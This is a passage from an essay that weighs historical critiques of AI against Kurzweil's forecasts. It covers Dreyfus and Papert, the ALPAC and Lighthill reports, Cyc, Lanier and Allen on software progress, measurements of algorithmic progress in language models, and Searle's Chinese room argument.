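Dreyfus argued that even with better programs, digital computers would face a boundary they could not cross, because they can only take in information that someone has made explicit. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every fact that could matter will never finish. If it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

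Seymour Papert, Minsky's collaborator at MIT, replied that people don't know about the goldenrod either. He wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that any man who is not superhumanly quick-witted and well informed will sometimes do worse than some other man. The example shows that a finite machine can't be infallible, which is no obstacle to human-level AI. It does leave the real engineering problem of getting a program to pick out the few facts that matter without looking at all the others.

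Dreyfus also argued that some definitions in chess are circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on whether a less valuable piece defends it, which side is ahead, and whether a forced mate is possible, but defining those things exactly requires saying which pieces are in danger. He concluded that a program must either use crude definitions and play badly or get stuck in a loop. Programmers used crude definitions and compensated by making their programs look further ahead, which was enough to beat the world champion in 1997.

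### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed the field's confidence on a single belief, that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps. In his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he divided that belief into four assumptions. He thought AI researchers needed at least one of them to be true and treated them as axioms when they were hypotheses.

The biological assumption is that the brain works by discrete operations, with neurons acting as on/off switches. Dreyfus cited research showing that signals build up gradually at the junctions between neurons before a neuron fires. He was right about the brain, but by the early 1970s few people in AI still disagreed. AI also doesn't need the assumption, because a digital computer can represent a graded quantity as a number to whatever precision is useful.

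The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information, whatever the neurons are doing. Newell and Simon had tested this by comparing their program's steps with those of a person solving the same logic problem. They reported a match with five exceptions. In one, the person realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of a formula and went back to correct it. The program did nothing equivalent. Dreyfus remarked that Galileo would not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That is harsh for a young science, but one person solving one logic problem was very weak evidence for a theory of human thought. Still, the failure of this assumption is a bigger problem for psychology than for AI because, as Dreyfus acknowledged, an engineer can build a machine that gets the right answers in a completely different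 way.

This objection doesn't apply to the epistemological assumption, which is that all knowledge can be put into formal terms, even if people don't hold it in that form. John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, took this position. Dreyfus replied that much of what people know is skill, such as how to drive or what to say to a friend who is upset, and that nobody has rules for it. The strength of his reply depends on what "formal" means. The record of the next few decades mostly supports him if it means rules about driving that a person could write down. But if any exact calculation that produces good driving is formal, then a neural network counts, because every step it takes is arithmetic, and his examples don't show that such a calculation is impossible.

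Finally, the ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a separate symbol can stand for. Dreyfus meant the examples of the horse race and the endangered chess piece to refute it, since in both cases what a fact means depends on many others. SHRDLU could work with a list of facts because Winograd had built its tabletop world from independent facts. Programmers who went beyond that kind of world soon ran into the problem Dreyfus described. But a program can also store information in a way that keeps its items connected, as the weights of a neural network do.

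### Two official verdicts

Within a decade of the 1965 paper, government bodies on both sides of the Atlantic had reached similar conclusions about the state of the research. In the United States, the agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, with Oettinger as a member. In November 1966 the committee reported that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It also considered Bar-Hillel's compromise, in which a human edits a machine draft, and found that in the case it examined this took slightly longer and cost more than human translation from scratch. American funding for the field collapsed, although the committee had recommended continued support for basic research on language and for tools to help translators. ALPAC's finding was mainly about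 cost and usefulness. It confirmed Bar-Hillel's judgment of the programs of the day but had little bearing on what later programs could do.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey AI. His 1973 report found that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. For example, Papert's memo gives 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess, so looking n turns ahead means considering 7ⁿ or 30ⁿ sequences.

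| Turns ahead | Checkers | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 590 trillion |

A computer that examined a million chess sequences a second would need twelve minutes to look six turns ahead and nearly nineteen years to look ten turns ahead. Making it a thousand times faster, which takes a decade if computing power doubles every year, would let it look only about two turns further in the same time. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects faster hardware alone to produce intelligence. Lighthill argued that the demonstrations were impressive because they took place in tiny worlds, where the combinatorial explosion hadn't yet begun.

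McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Much of their work was an attempt to control it, sometimes with great success. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, lets a program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice. In the best case it reduces the number of sequences to roughly the square root, so 729 million becomes a few tens of thousands, and the program still picks the same move. Growth remains exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead. Lighthill was right that general search would not scale to the real world, but that didn't mean every method had to search that way. The British government still cut support for AI at most universities.

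### Brittle experts and the Cyc project

Expert systems such as MYCIN were partly a response to these problems. A program with several hundred good rules about one subject has much less searching to do. But it has no information outside that subject, which makes it brittle, meaning that it fails badly rather than gradually when given a case its makers had not foreseen.

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, gave a program for diagnosing skin diseases a description of his rusty old car, and it diagnosed measles. The reddish-brown spots satisfied its rules for a rash, and it had no rule requiring the patient to be alive. Even a doctor who remembered little dermatology would not make that mistake. McCarthy found a more worrying case in MYCIN. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably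 kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhoea first. MYCIN had rules linking bacteria to drugs but none about what happens to a patient during treatment.

Dreyfus could reasonably see both cases as confirmation of his view. The specialists had supplied the rules of their professions but left out what everyone knows, because it had not occurred to them to include it.

Lenat drew the opposite conclusion, that somebody should write all the common-sense knowledge down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in Texas to build something very close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His staff entered the knowledge by hand in a language based on formal logic, including that people have to be alive to fall ill, that things cannot be in two places at once, and that a container is bigger than what it contains. A separate program, the inference engine, combined these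 statements to answer questions. Given the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, such a system can work out which kind of pen John's box was in.

Cyc became by far the largest project of its type. Over about four decades, Lenat's team spent well over a thousand person-years on it and entered tens of millions of statements. The company that took over the project sold it for practical uses, including helping medical researchers find suitable patients in hospital records. But Lenat had hoped that after enough work by hand Cyc would be able to learn the rest by reading, and it never became able to take over from the people typing. It also didn't make ordinary software less brittle, which had been the reason for building it. Cyc is the best test anyone has made of the idea that common sense can be written down as explicit statements, and the result was useful but fell far short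 of human common sense.

### Papert's memo and a game of chess

AI researchers replied angrily to Dreyfus, and Papert's memo, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, is the most detailed example. Papert thought Dreyfus knew so little about programming that he called some programs impossible when a beginner could write them. He also thought Dreyfus had collected the technical problems Newell and Simon reported in their own programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs.

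Papert makes some good arguments among the insults. His main one is that when one algorithm fails, Dreyfus concludes that the problem has no solution. For example, Dreyfus writes as if the only way to find an item in a long list were to check every item in turn, and concludes that computers would be too slow. But a list in alphabetical order, such as a telephone directory, can be searched without checking every entry.

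Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring numbers. Dreyfus had put checkers among the things computers can do, and chess among those where they could make only limited progress, because a program can explore checkers as many as twenty moves deep. With seven legal moves per turn, a full search to that depth would cover 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion, sequences and take some 2,500 years at a million a second. Papert was right that no machine could do this and that the two games differ only in degree. Dreyfus had also judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, which is the question Kurzweil tries to answer with his whole case.

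In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game and added only Dreyfus's sentence from 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the sentence was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction.

Dreyfus had a point about the sentence. But in the same paper he called the boundary of what computers could do "near", and argued that significant developments in areas like chess would require an entirely different sort of computer. Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital computer and played respectable tournament chess. Papert asked whether that was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If only a world champion would count, he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded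 when they hoped only for ordinary human competence.

Papert was much less convincing about the state of the field. He insisted that it was not stagnating but maturing as a young science, as aviation had when specialists in particular problems replaced inventors who built whole aeroplanes. He wrote this five years before the Lighthill report and a little over a year after the ALPAC report on machine translation, a field that had in fact stagnated. Papert argued better than Dreyfus about what is possible, but Dreyfus had a better sense of how long it would take.

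### Does one method's failure count against all?

Kurzweil replied to Kapor that much criticism of AI is really criticism of expert systems. If he is right, most of this evidence, including the stalled programs, the car diagnosed with measles and the disappointments of Cyc, shows only the limits of hand-written rules.

This is correct as a point of logic, and Dreyfus's own diagnosis strengthens it. He argued that chess, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had all stalled because programmers were trying to reduce thought to explicit steps. If so, these are closer to one failure than to four independent ones, and they provide little evidence about a method that doesn't share their cause.

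Dreyfus seems to have seen this himself. He approvingly quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer that works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus and Dreyfus later drew a distinction very close to Kurzweil's, between a school of AI research based on logic and problem solving and one based on statistics, learning and the simulation of neurons. However, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Dreyfus's early critique also applies to the perceptron, the neural network that Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958 as a step towards an electronic brain.

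In 1965 the real disagreement would have been over digital computers. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could therefore simulate it. He dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the equations that describe what happens in the brain, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. Kurzweil relies on brain scanning to overcome the first objection and exponential growth in computing to overcome the second. Neural networks running on digital chips now do much of what Dreyfus thought would need a new kind of machine, and their makers did not have to find the brain's equations first.

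Kurzweil's reply doesn't answer all of the old criticism, though. Bar-Hillel's sentence tests for knowledge that a translator of any design needs. The car with measles likewise illustrates a requirement for human-level AI, however it is built.

The other part of the argument that still holds is about researchers' overconfidence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes repeated cycles since the 1950s of optimism and heavy investment followed by disappointment and cuts, and attributes them partly to how little anyone understands about intelligence. A change of method doesn't fix that. If the people who knew the most about symbolic AI were wrong by decades about how hard the rest of the problem was, the people who know the most about the next method may be wrong too. This is a reason to put wide margins around any date, including 2029, but not a reason to expect failure.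 The list of disappointments also gets out of date. Mitchell's examples in 2021 were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions, and within two years hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots.

### First steps and the singularity

Dreyfus returned to the argument in 2012, in a paper on the history of first-step fallacies, which he aimed at believers in the singularity. He credited Bar-Hillel with the idea. People who reason this way, he wrote, have already assumed that there will be a successful last step, but climbing a hill doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky by continuing. He saw no reason to believe that AI was getting closer to its goal, or even that the goal was possible, and if it is impossible, it makes no sense to speak of gradual progress towards it.

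This objection weakens part of Kurzweil's case. Around 2001 he cited working models of several dozen brain regions as grounds for expecting models of all of them, but the regions that researchers model first may well be the easy ones. The objection applies much less to his hardware forecast, which rests on a measured quantity that had been growing for most of a century. A fallacy in the reasoning also doesn't make the conclusion false. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and anyone who took it as proof that people would soon fly across the Atlantic was reasoning badly, yet two British airmen made the crossing nonstop in 1919. Dreyfus offers no way to tell beforehand whether a first step is more like the Wrights' flight or climbing a tree.

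He also argued that the singularity is a religious hope expressed in technical terms, in which materialists who can't bear the thought of dying expect machines to digitise them and make them immortal. That may be true of some of them, perhaps including Kurzweil, but people can want something badly and still be right about when it will arrive.

Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how critics of the current enthusiasm for AI cite the 1965 paper as a vindicated prophecy, and sets Papert's reply against it. In the most careful assessment of the paper, *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) called its predictions "astoundingly prescient" for their time. They credited Dreyfus with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and with giving good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and the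 role of unconscious processes in recognising things. They criticised him for taking his predictions to extremes. He said AI was close to its limits, advised that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods. They were more impressed by his successes because he was an outsider with no expertise in AI, whom computer scientists at the time had decent reasons to ignore.

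The grade is a little generous. One of the predictions counted as correct is Dreyfus's claim that decent chess computers were still a long way off, but he lost to one within two years.

In the online discussion of the grading, one reader raised the more basic objection that Dreyfus always gave the same answer, that machines would not do it. A program that answers "A" every time will score 75% on a test in which three quarters of the items belong to class A, without having learned anything. Similarly, someone who says "no" to every AI forecast will look wise as long as most forecasts are too optimistic. Another participant replied that Dreyfus was no great prophet in general, but had been right about AI in 1965 when most experts were wrong, and had given correct explanations. That defence holds for translation, where he and Bar-Hillel identified what the programs were missing. It is weaker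 for chess, where he also identified something that people do and programs didn't, but the programs went on to win without it.

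## The argument that software does not keep pace with hardware

Methods that learn from data escape much of the old criticism of hand-written rules, but people still have to invent and program them. More computing power does not obviously help with that. A faster processor will run a bad program faster, but the answers will still be bad. Two well-known attacks on Kurzweil start from this point, one published in 2000 by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, and the other in 2011 by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves.

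### Software that breaks before it bends

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, accepted that computing power was doubling about every year and a half, and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he rejected the belief that software would get better as computing power grew. He called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that programmers did not write much better software as computers got much faster. In the 1970s he had hated the Unix operating system. By 2000 the industry's great hope was Linux, which he considered the same thing under a new name.

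Lanier admitted he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases and networks. But he thought the core software techniques had fallen far behind the hardware.

Lanier blamed software's failure to keep pace with hardware mainly on brittleness. The word usually describes a program that fails badly on a case its makers did not foresee, but Lanier used it more broadly, to mean that software "breaks before it bends" and so "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". One wrong character can stop a program from running at all, whereas one loose bolt only slightly weakens a bridge.

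Brittleness leads to lock-in, because programmers who fear that any change might break something leave old code alone and build on top of it. As a program grows, more of it consists of code written years ago for other purposes, and the pieces are incompatible in small ways that are hard to find and fix. Careful planning would make the next programmer's job easier, but it is slow and expensive. Lanier thought that faster processors made this worse, because companies rushed out new versions to take advantage of them. He expected "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone alive doing maintenance, if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre.

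He also considered two ways of doing without programmers. One is to let software evolve, by generating variations of a program and keeping those that work best. More than a decade of research had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software better in general. The other is to run a neural network on top of an old system such as Linux and wait until it is big and fast enough to work out how to rewrite the system underneath. Lanier doubted this because, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. For example, germs soon evolve resistance to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

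That was a reasonable generalisation in 2000, but neural networks have proved an exception. The program that trains a language model changes little while it runs, but the model's weights change so much that it learns to translate, write code and hold a conversation.

### The index that took all night

Lanier's argument about scale is separate from his complaints about programmers. Around 1990 his laptop had a program that searched his files by their content. To make searches fast, the program indexed all the files in advance, which took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was much faster and had much more storage, but indexing took all night.

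Part of his explanation is that, for many tasks, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. If a program has to compare every file with every other file, the work grows with the square of the number of files. A computer whose speed doubles every eighteen months is about a hundred times faster after ten years (2^(10/1.5) ≈ 100). If the comparison took one hour at the start and the number of files has grown by a factor of g over those ten years, it then takes g²/100 hours, compared with g/100 hours for a one-hour job whose work grows in proportion to the number of files.

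| Growth in files | Work grows in proportion | Work grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 32 times | 19 minutes | 10 hours |
| 100 times | 1 hour | 100 hours |

When a task's running time grows with the square of the number of files, a computer a hundred times faster can handle only ten times as many files in an hour. With 32 times as many files, the job takes all night, as Lanier's did.

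This probably isn't what happened to his laptop, because an indexing program doesn't have to compare files with one another. It can read each file once and note which words it contains, so the work grows only a little faster than the amount of text. Lanier's second explanation fits better. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data to and from them, so the processor could not get data fast enough to use its full speed. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single measure of computing power, because the slowest part of a computer often limits what the whole machine can do.

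Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outrun all these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". That condition matters because a better algorithm is such an achievement. He also left open whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people make mistakes when they write it. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if Kurzweil's forecasts were at all credible.

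### Kurzweil's defence of software

Kurzweil answered in part that Lanier remembered old computers too fondly, and invited him to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old one. He argued that modern programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more functions, and that faster processors would soon remove the delays if users were content with the old functions. As for lock-in, he pointed out that the internet was still expanding in every direction despite depending on an enormous and complicated infrastructure.

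He also denied that complex software has to be unreliable. He cited the programs that land aircraft and the programs that monitor patients in critical care, which very rarely fail. But Lanier had said that complex software could not be both reliable and easy to modify, and the makers of landing systems keep them reliable partly by changing the software as little as they can.

For evidence that software improves, Kurzweil turned to speech recognition, a business he knew well.

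| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Recognises continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Training it needs | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

The later program had a hundred times the vocabulary at a hundredth of the price. That is a ten-thousandfold improvement in words per dollar, or a doubling about every fourteen months, not counting the gains in accuracy.

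The comparison is weaker than it looks, because computers improved over the same period. At Kurzweil's own rate of one doubling a year, a dollar bought about 65,000 times as much computing power by the end of those sixteen years, and recognising more words takes more computation. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better programming and how much from faster chips. The price also depends on the number of customers, since a company can copy a finished program for almost nothing and spread the cost of writing it over everyone who buys it. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition was getting better.

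Kurzweil's reply about brittleness was much stronger. In pattern recognition, engineers mostly used what he called self-organising methods. These included neural networks, genetic algorithms (which imitate evolution) and Markov models (which estimate how likely each sound or word is to follow the one before). Well-designed methods of this kind can produce subtle behaviour that the designer did not write and could not have predicted. A system can therefore become more complex without a matching increase in hand-written instructions that might break. He added that this was not an easy short cut to intelligence.

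Neural networks do bend in Lanier's sense. Deleting a random line from an ordinary program often makes it crash, but slightly changing a few of a large network's weights usually has almost no effect on its answers. Lanier had complained that software requires perfection in a statistical universe, and neural networks are statistical. They can still give absurd answers, but they can work without a person getting every detail right.

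### Twenty-eight years at two speeds

Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that programmers were improving more slowly than processors. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He based this on his own experience, in which teams of three or four people were doing in a few months what 25 years earlier would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year.

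These numbers are consistent. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months, and three or four people working for three months is 9 to 12, so productivity had risen 12- to 16-fold. Doubling every six years for 25 years gives 2^(25/6), or about 18. The estimate rests on one man's recollection of his own companies, though no critic would call it too low.

Continuing both trends from 2001 to 2029 gives very different results:

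Hardware: 2²⁸ ≈ 270 million times better.

Programmers: 2^(28/6) ≈ 25 times more productive.

Hardware and programmer productivity both improve exponentially, as Kurzweil insisted, but between 2001 and 2029 the gain in hardware is more than ten million times as large as the gain in productivity. A program that would have taken 10,000 person-years to write in 2001 would still take about 400 in 2029. Nobody knows how many person-years it would take to program a human mind by hand, but Cyc took well over a thousand without coming close to common sense.

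So Kurzweil's case needs a source of software other than programmers, preferably one that improves as computers do. He proposed the human brain, and complained that Lanier had ignored this proposal. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had written software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. A speech recogniser that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said earlier systems could not do.

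He also wrote that copying the brain was not the only route to human-level AI. Self-organising methods are another possible source of software, because they use data and computation to do work that a programmer would otherwise have to do. In 2001 Kurzweil gave this possibility much less weight than copying the brain, but it has since become the more important of the two.

### Allen and Greaves on AI research

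Allen and Greaves made the argument again in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. They were disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, but most of their argument also applies to his prediction for 2029. In a passage reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they pointed out that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". Somebody would also have to write smarter programs, and they saw no law ensuring that this would happen by the predicted date.

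AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the argument around three possible sources of the software: understanding the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought neuroscience was progressing far too slowly for the first two, because of a "complexity brake" that makes natural systems harder to understand the deeper one goes. They were hardly more hopeful about building from scratch. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software".

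Their evidence was the state of AI in 2011. An excellent chess program could not use its skill to play other games. The best programs for medical diagnosis contained very detailed knowledge of the human body but "can't deduce that a tightrope walker would ...", as quoted in Fookeer's *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?* A person gets this right at once, even without having thought about it before.

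Allen and Greaves traced this failure to the order in which AI researchers worked. Children first pick up general knowledge of the world and then add knowledge of particular subjects. Researchers had mostly done the reverse, building systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and then trying to combine them into something general. This had not worked well, although Allen and Greaves thought IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, might be a promising sign. The few projects that started with general knowledge, such as Cyc, had also had limited success. Allen and Greaves expected that AI would need many more discoveries, including some "Nobel-quality theories".

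This diagnosis was very good, which makes the poor forecast more interesting. Developers train today's language models in roughly the order that Allen and Greaves attributed to children, first on text about almost everything and then for particular kinds of work. But they did not need a deep theory of cognition to do this. The Nobel-quality theories may also have existed already, since the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks that mostly dated from the 1980s.

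Their chess example has held up in part. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each, so learning chess did not help AlphaZero play Go.

The tightrope example has not held up, because language models draw this inference easily. In a 2011 online discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter suspected that by the time an AI could do that, strong AI in Kurzweil's sense would probably not be far off. That seems like too much weight to give the example. Tightrope walkers and balance often appear together in text, so a network can learn the connection without being able to work out everything else a person could about walking on a rope. Failure was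 good evidence about the programs of 2011, because they lacked everyday knowledge of every kind, but success on one sentence is much weaker evidence about a program trained on a large part of the internet.

### What linear programming can show

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He answered the charge that his law of accelerating returns is not a physical law by saying that the laws of thermodynamics also come from large numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict where one molecule of a gas will go, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. Similarly, he thought, nobody can predict which research project will succeed, but the overall trend is smooth. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* criticized this reply, suggesting that Kurzweil assumed people would solve all the hard problems to come because they had solved hard problems in the past.

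Kurzweil's best evidence that software improves exponentially came from *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The evidence concerns linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from a limited supply of labour and materials. The report cited the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, who had looked at one production-planning problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

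Going from 82 years, or about 43 million minutes, to one minute is a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. On this problem, software improved faster than hardware, with the algorithms doubling in efficiency about once a year and processors doubling in speed every eighteen months.

Lanier's squared task helps explain how an algorithm can improve so much. Suppose someone wants to find duplicates among a million files. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. If the program first sorts the files by their contents, identical ones end up next to each other, and sorting takes only about 20 million comparisons. The better method is about 25,000 times faster. With a thousand files, it would be only about 50 times faster. The advantage of a better algorithm often grows as the problem gets larger,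 which is when Lanier expected software to get into trouble.

Linear programming is an unusually favourable example, though. Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected the histories of 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. For large problems, 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware under Moore's law. The rest had improved more slowly, and an AI system may depend on some of them.

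A more basic difference is also that the 1988 program could already solve Grötschel's problem, given 82 years, whereas in 2011 nobody had a program with human-level intelligence that was merely too slow. The figures are good evidence against the view that only hardware improves exponentially, but not against Allen and Greaves's complaint that nobody knew what program to write.

AI Impacts made a similar criticism of Allen and Greaves, who had described progress in AI as slow and the goal as distant without measuring either. It is impossible to tell from such descriptions whether researchers will reach the goal by a particular date. In 2011 neither side had a good measure of progress towards general abilities.

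### Measuring progress in language models

Language models made it possible to measure some software progress, because they all do the same basic task. A researcher can give two models the same text, score how well each predicts the next word, and compare how much computation they took to train. If a newer model gets the same score with half the training computation, algorithms have improved by a factor of two. This is what researchers usually mean by algorithmic progress.

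Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, published the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its size, the amount of training data and the year, and attributed the effect of the year to better methods. They found that the computation needed for a given score had halved about every eight months. The plausible range was wide, from five to fourteen months, but even fourteen months is much faster than Kurzweil's six-year doubling time for programmers' productivity.

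The two rates measure different things, namely the work programmers get done and the computation their methods save. Lanier's file index got slower on a faster machine, but language models needed less and less computation for the same result. Despite the difference in what is measured, Epoch's estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that AI software does not improve while hardware improves rapidly.

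Ho and colleagues also found that the growth in computation had improved performance even more than the new algorithms had. This counts against Allen and Greaves's argument. They were right that running an old program faster doesn't make it smarter, but a learning program can use extra computation to train a bigger network on more data. That training produces different and usually better weights, so faster machines do help make programs smarter.

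Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made the most serious challenge to Epoch's estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find out which innovations had produced the gain, which they put at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the important innovations of the period and measured how much computation each one saved. Together these innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. The combined factor of under 100 left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

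They found much of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one word at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of everything so far. Transformers replaced them and can use all the earlier words directly. This saved only a modest amount of computation in small models, but transformers improved faster than LSTMs as the researchers used more computation.

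Suppose a new method starts out twice as efficient as the old one, and its advantage doubles every time the computation grows tenfold. With a million times more computation, which is six tenfold increases, the new method is 2 × 2⁶ = 128 times as efficient, even though nobody has improved the algorithm. The reported gain could therefore be anywhere from twofold to 128-fold, depending on the size of the models tested.

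Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments to larger models and could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers. Over eleven years, that is one doubling about every ten months, close to Epoch's rate. For small models, the total was less than 100, so the doubling time was at least twenty months. That rate is still much faster than Kurzweil's estimate for programmers, but slower than a yearly doubling in hardware.

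Which rate applies depends on the developer. A company that trains the largest possible models gets the large gain, while a university laboratory with a fixed budget gets much less. The result is mixed for Kurzweil. His forecast depends on the frontier, where progress has been very fast. But in his 2025 account of how he arrived at 2029, he multiplied hardware gains by software gains as if they were independent. If most of the software gain appears only when computers get bigger, a slowdown in hardware would slow software progress too.

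The finding also damages his comparison with a gas. A gas is predictable because no single molecule has much effect on the whole. If one invention accounts for most of a decade's algorithmic progress, the trend depends heavily on when somebody makes the next big one. The evidence supports Allen and Greaves's claim that important breakthroughs come at irregular times.

How well a model predicts the next word is a narrow measure, and more recent work uses tests of what models can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues, from Epoch and Google DeepMind, put models and tests on one scale, so that models that took different tests could be compared. A model's position depends on which tests it does well on and how hard those tests are for other models. The researchers then estimated how much less computation newer models needed to reach the same position. Their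 estimates of algorithmic progress were somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Another approach is to measure the price of using a model after its training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. They attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Test scores can overstate the ability of recent models if their makers train them with the tests in mind, so the true figure may be lower. Even a factor of two a year would match the rate that Kurzweil assumed for hardware in 2001, and he had expected programmers to take six years to achieve the same doubling.

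## Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding

Lanier, Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone would write the software for human-level AI on Kurzweil's schedule. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that even if someone did, a computer running it could give perfect answers and still understand nothing, because running a program is never enough to produce a mind.

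### Inside the Chinese room

Searle aimed his 1980 paper mainly at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion because it had a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI took this to mean that the program literally understood the story.

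Searle tested the claim by imagining that he did the computer's job himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, so Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. The rules identify characters only by their shapes, so he can follow them.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules about which characters to send back in response. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program.
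4. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
5. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

To the people outside, Searle's Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese story is about. He has everything that the program could give a computer, so he concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running the program either. He meant that its understanding would be zero, not just poor like his own understanding of German.

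In later work Searle condensed the argument into three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have meaning. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Form alone does not give meaning.

If all three premises are true, running a program is not enough by itself to have a mind. Few people deny that programs are formal or that thoughts are about things, so the dispute is almost entirely over whether form alone can give meaning. Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that it can't.

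Searle believed that machines can think, because he considered the brain a biological machine. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of something else, and that an artificial brain could think if it had a real brain's power to cause thoughts.

### Systems, robots and water pipes

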